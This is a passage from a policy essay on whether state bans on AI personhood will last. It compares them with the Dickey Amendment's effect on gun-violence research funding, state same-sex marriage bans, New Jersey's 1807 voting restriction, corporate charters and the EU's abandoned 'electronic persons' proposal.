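| 2009–2012 | $0.10 million |

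The fall from the first row to the last is indeed 96%. Other years give similar results. Everytown for Gun Safety's *CDC funding for gun injury prevention fell by 92 percent* gives a 92% drop between 1996 and 2019. But the figure covers only one centre at one agency, while The Regulatory Review's wording implies that it covers all research on gun violence.

The decline was also gradual. Spending fell by about 55% in the first four years, which is unsurprising because Congress had just removed an amount equal to the programme's whole budget. The later decline is better evidence that the amendment discouraged officials. PolitiFact reports that the CDC kept funding some gun studies for a while, and that the money plummeted after Rosenberg lost his job in 1999. The amendment's effect seems to have depended on who was in charge.

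People disagree about how much research the country lost. Mayors Against Illegal Guns reported that academic publishing on gun violence fell by 60% between 1996 and 2010. Lott, a prominent critic of gun control, told Congress in *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms* (2019) that this was a fall in firearm papers as a share of all papers. He counted roughly as many firearm articles in medical journals in 2012 as in 1996, and found that only about 3% of firearm papers published from 1992 to 2013 named the federal government as a funder.

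By Lott's own count, though, the total number of medical articles grew by 133% over the same period, so firearms research stayed flat while the rest of medicine grew. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* covered more than medical journals and found that publications on gun violence declined in the clinical, life and social sciences for about a decade from around 2000. The amendment probably slowed research, but by much less than 96%.

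The record of the Justice Department's research institute, which the amendment didn't cover, makes the cause harder to identify. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) write in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* that the institute kept funding gun research after 1996. But Mayors Against Illegal Guns counted 32 gun studies it funded between 1993 and 1999, and none it had publicly funded under President Barack Obama by early 2013. Either the caution spread to the institute anyway, or officials had other reasons to lose interest.

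### How the research money came back

Telling officials that research was legal restored little of it. In 2013 Obama directed the CDC and other health agencies to study gun violence. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), to which Congress had extended the restriction in 2011, then funded three studies explicitly about firearm injuries, according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*.

In 2018 Congress added a line to a spending bill noting that the health secretary considered the CDC free to study the causes of gun violence. The CDC had told a senator much the same two years earlier. Good Morning America pointed out that the new line left the Dickey Amendment unchanged.

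The bigger change came in 2019, when Congress approved $25 million for the research, according to *Intimate Partner Violence, Firearm Injuries and Homicides*. The CDC and the NIH each still receive $12.5 million a year under the 2026 budget, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). The House's bill and the president's budget request would both have eliminated the CDC's share. That share is now more than three times what the agency spent before the amendment, even after adjusting for inflation.

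Congress did this without repealing the amendment. Jay Dickey, the congressman who had proposed it, later told The Huffington Post that he wished the research had continued.

The Dickey Amendment differs from the AI personhood bans in several ways. The bans don't affect research budgets, and most people who study AI consciousness work for universities, nonprofits and companies, many of them outside the four states. A powerful lobby also monitored whether the CDC obeyed the Dickey Amendment, but nobody seems to be watching state agencies for signs of interest in AI personhood.

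One reason a ban on AI personhood could last longer than the Dickey Amendment is that it never comes up for renewal. Congress has put the Dickey Amendment into its annual spending laws since 1997, according to Giffords' *Here Are the Gun Violence Research Projects the CDC Is Funding*, so it can reconsider the amendment each year.

Cautious officials may avoid more than a law forbids when they can't tell where its limits are, and in this respect the comparison with gun research holds. Suppose a Utah agency wanted to test AI agents that pay for their own repairs from the agency's accounts. The ban allows this, but a lawyer might advise against it because the accounts look a little like AI property. A few refusals of this kind would be better evidence of signalling than the history of gun research.

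### State bans on same-sex marriage

The state bans on same-sex marriage are an earlier example of legislators denying a legal status before courts granted it. Unlike the AI bans, those laws denied rights to people, so the comparison covers only how lawmakers passed the bans and how the bans ended.

In 1993 Hawaii's Supreme Court held that the state would need a compelling reason to keep refusing marriage licences to same-sex couples. No state was issuing such licences yet, but legislators elsewhere feared having to recognise same-sex marriages from Hawaii. In 1995 Utah passed a law against recognising such marriages, and most states had a similar law within a few years.

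These statutes had a weakness, which was that a state court could overrule them by relying on the state's constitution. After the highest court in Massachusetts ruled for same-sex couples in 2003, opponents elsewhere put bans into state constitutions. Voters in 13 states approved such amendments in 2004 alone, and about 30 states had one by 2012. The two kinds of ban ended differently:

| State | Kind of ban | How it ended |
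|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Statute, 1998 | The state Supreme Court struck it down in 2009 |
| Minnesota | Statute, 1997 | The legislature replaced it in 2013 |
| California | Statute, 2000 | The state Supreme Court struck it down in 2008 |
| California | Amendment, 2008 | A federal court's ruling against it took effect in 2013 |
| Utah | Amendment, 2004 | Federal courts struck it down in 2013 and 2014 |
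| Nevada | Amendment, 2002 | A federal court struck it down in 2014, and voters deleted it in 2020 |

Minnesota had a statutory ban on same-sex marriage, and in November 2012 its voters narrowly rejected an amendment that would have added the ban to the constitution. Six months later the legislature legalised same-sex marriage. If the amendment had passed, legislators would have needed another statewide vote to undo it. Delaware, Hawaii and Illinois also replaced their statutory bans in 2013.

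No state's voters repealed a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage before the US Supreme Court ended all the remaining bans in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), although Gallup found that support had risen from 27% in 1996 to 60% in 2015. Nevada's voters were the first to repeal a ban, in 2020, six years after it became unenforceable.

All four AI bans are statutes, the kind of ban that legislators found easier to undo. They also leave state courts free to rule on constitutional grounds. But undoing the marriage bans, whether in legislatures or in court, depended on the people affected. Same-sex couples could sue because the US Constitution guarantees equal protection to every "person" and nobody doubted that they were persons. They could also vote, as could their relatives and friends.

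An AI system has neither advantage. To claim equal protection, it would first have to persuade a court that it was a person. Repeal therefore depends on enough humans wanting it, perhaps because their businesses would profit or because they have come to believe that AI systems can suffer. The marriage bans may make bans on AI personhood look easier to repeal than they are.

### Why a grant might be harder to undo

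A grant of rights might be even harder to repeal than a ban. If so, a cautious state would do better to start with the ban. But AI Frontiers warns that bans could "lock in decisions we later regret".

Suppose that in 2030 Utah lets AI systems own property, and by 2040 they hold $5 billion. Repeal would then threaten the systems, the banks that lent to them and their employees, all of whom could pay for lobbyists. Social Security similarly gave older Americans the means to defend the program.

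Property that AI systems already owned would also raise a constitutional problem, because a state has to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. The state could stop AI systems from acquiring more, but it would still have to deal lawfully with what they had. When a company dissolves, its owners get whatever remains after its debts are paid, but an AI system that owned property for itself might have no owner to receive it.

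A similar problem arose with corporate charters. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not rewrite a college's charter because the charter was a contract. States responded by reserving the power to amend the charters they granted later. A legislature that created an AI status could do the same, and could decide in advance who would receive the property if the status ended. Those provisions would remove some of the legal obstacles to repeal, but lobbyists could still oppose it.

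Repealing a ban, in contrast, doesn't have to take anything from anyone. A state can move from a ban to a grant by passing one statute, but it might be unable to withdraw the grant later.

### Evidence that grants outlast denials

History only partly supports this argument. California's court decision allowing same-sex couples to marry took effect in June 2008, and voters overturned it with a ban that November. About 18,000 couples had married in between. In 2009 the state's Supreme Court upheld the ban but ruled that those marriages remained valid.

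In a much older case, however, the denial outlasted the grant. New Jersey's constitution of 1776 let some women vote if they owned enough property. After 31 years, in 1807, the legislature restricted voting to white men by an ordinary statute, and the state's women did not regain the vote until 1920, 113 years later. The women who had the vote could not protect it because they were a small group and no woman sat in the legislature.

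Freitas-Groff's results also count against a general rule that grants outlast denials. He found no evidence that support for policies grew after they passed, as it should have if policies usually created their own defenders. Rejections also lasted: more than 60% of the policies that narrowly failed were still not in force a century later. However, few if any of those policies created a new kind of property owner, so his results may not apply to AI systems that can earn and spend money.

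Denials can have defenders too. Ohio's manufacturers helped to pass that state's ban on lawsuits with nature as the plaintiff. For AI, the obvious defenders are the companies that own the systems. If an AI system earns $1 million a year, its owner keeps the money today and would lose some of it under a law that let the system keep its earnings. A ban costs owners nothing now, and they would have more to gain from keeping it as AI becomes more valuable.

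Grants are probably harder to undo when they let the holder accumulate wealth and spend it on politics. This is a good reason to be careful about AI property rights. It is a weaker objection to a narrow protection, such as a rule against deleting certain systems, because that would give an AI system nothing to spend.

The argument also compares a ban only with a grant, but a state could do neither. A state with no law on AI personhood hasn't given AI systems anything that would be hard to take back. A ban adds to this only by stopping a court, city or agency from making its own grant. That has some value, because a ruling could create property rights before legislators noticed. But legislators could usually override a common-law ruling within a session or two, and a ruling based on the constitution would override the ban anyway.

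### Europe's "electronic persons"

The European Union dropped its idea of making robots "electronic persons" before any robot held that status. On February 16, 2017, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on robotics by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including electronic personhood for the most sophisticated autonomous robots.

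In 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and other fields signed an open letter against giving robots legal personality. They argued that the idea was based on an overestimate of what robots could do, and that neither human rights nor company law offered a suitable model for it. The European Commission left the idea out of the AI strategy it published that April. In 2019 an expert group that the Commission had appointed concluded that robots did not need legal personality, because existing people and organisations could bear the liability. By October 2020 the European Parliament had changed its position, and it declared in a new resolution on AI liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

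The EU's reversal on legal personhood for robots fits the theory that grants become hard to undo only once someone holds them, but it is a weak test because the EU never made a grant. No robot had money in its own name and no insurer had sold a policy to one, so nobody lost anything when the EU changed its mind. If the EU had created the status in 2018, thousands of insured robots might have existed by 2020. To repeal it, legislators would have had to decide what happened to the robots' funds and to unpaid claims against them, and nobody knows whether that would have stopped the repeal.

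The episode is better evidence that a government can reject AI personhood for now without banning it. The EU had no law excluding AI personhood in 2017, and ordinary criticism was enough to defeat the proposal within four years. The 2020 resolution does not bind later parliaments, so the EU could reconsider the idea without repealing anything.
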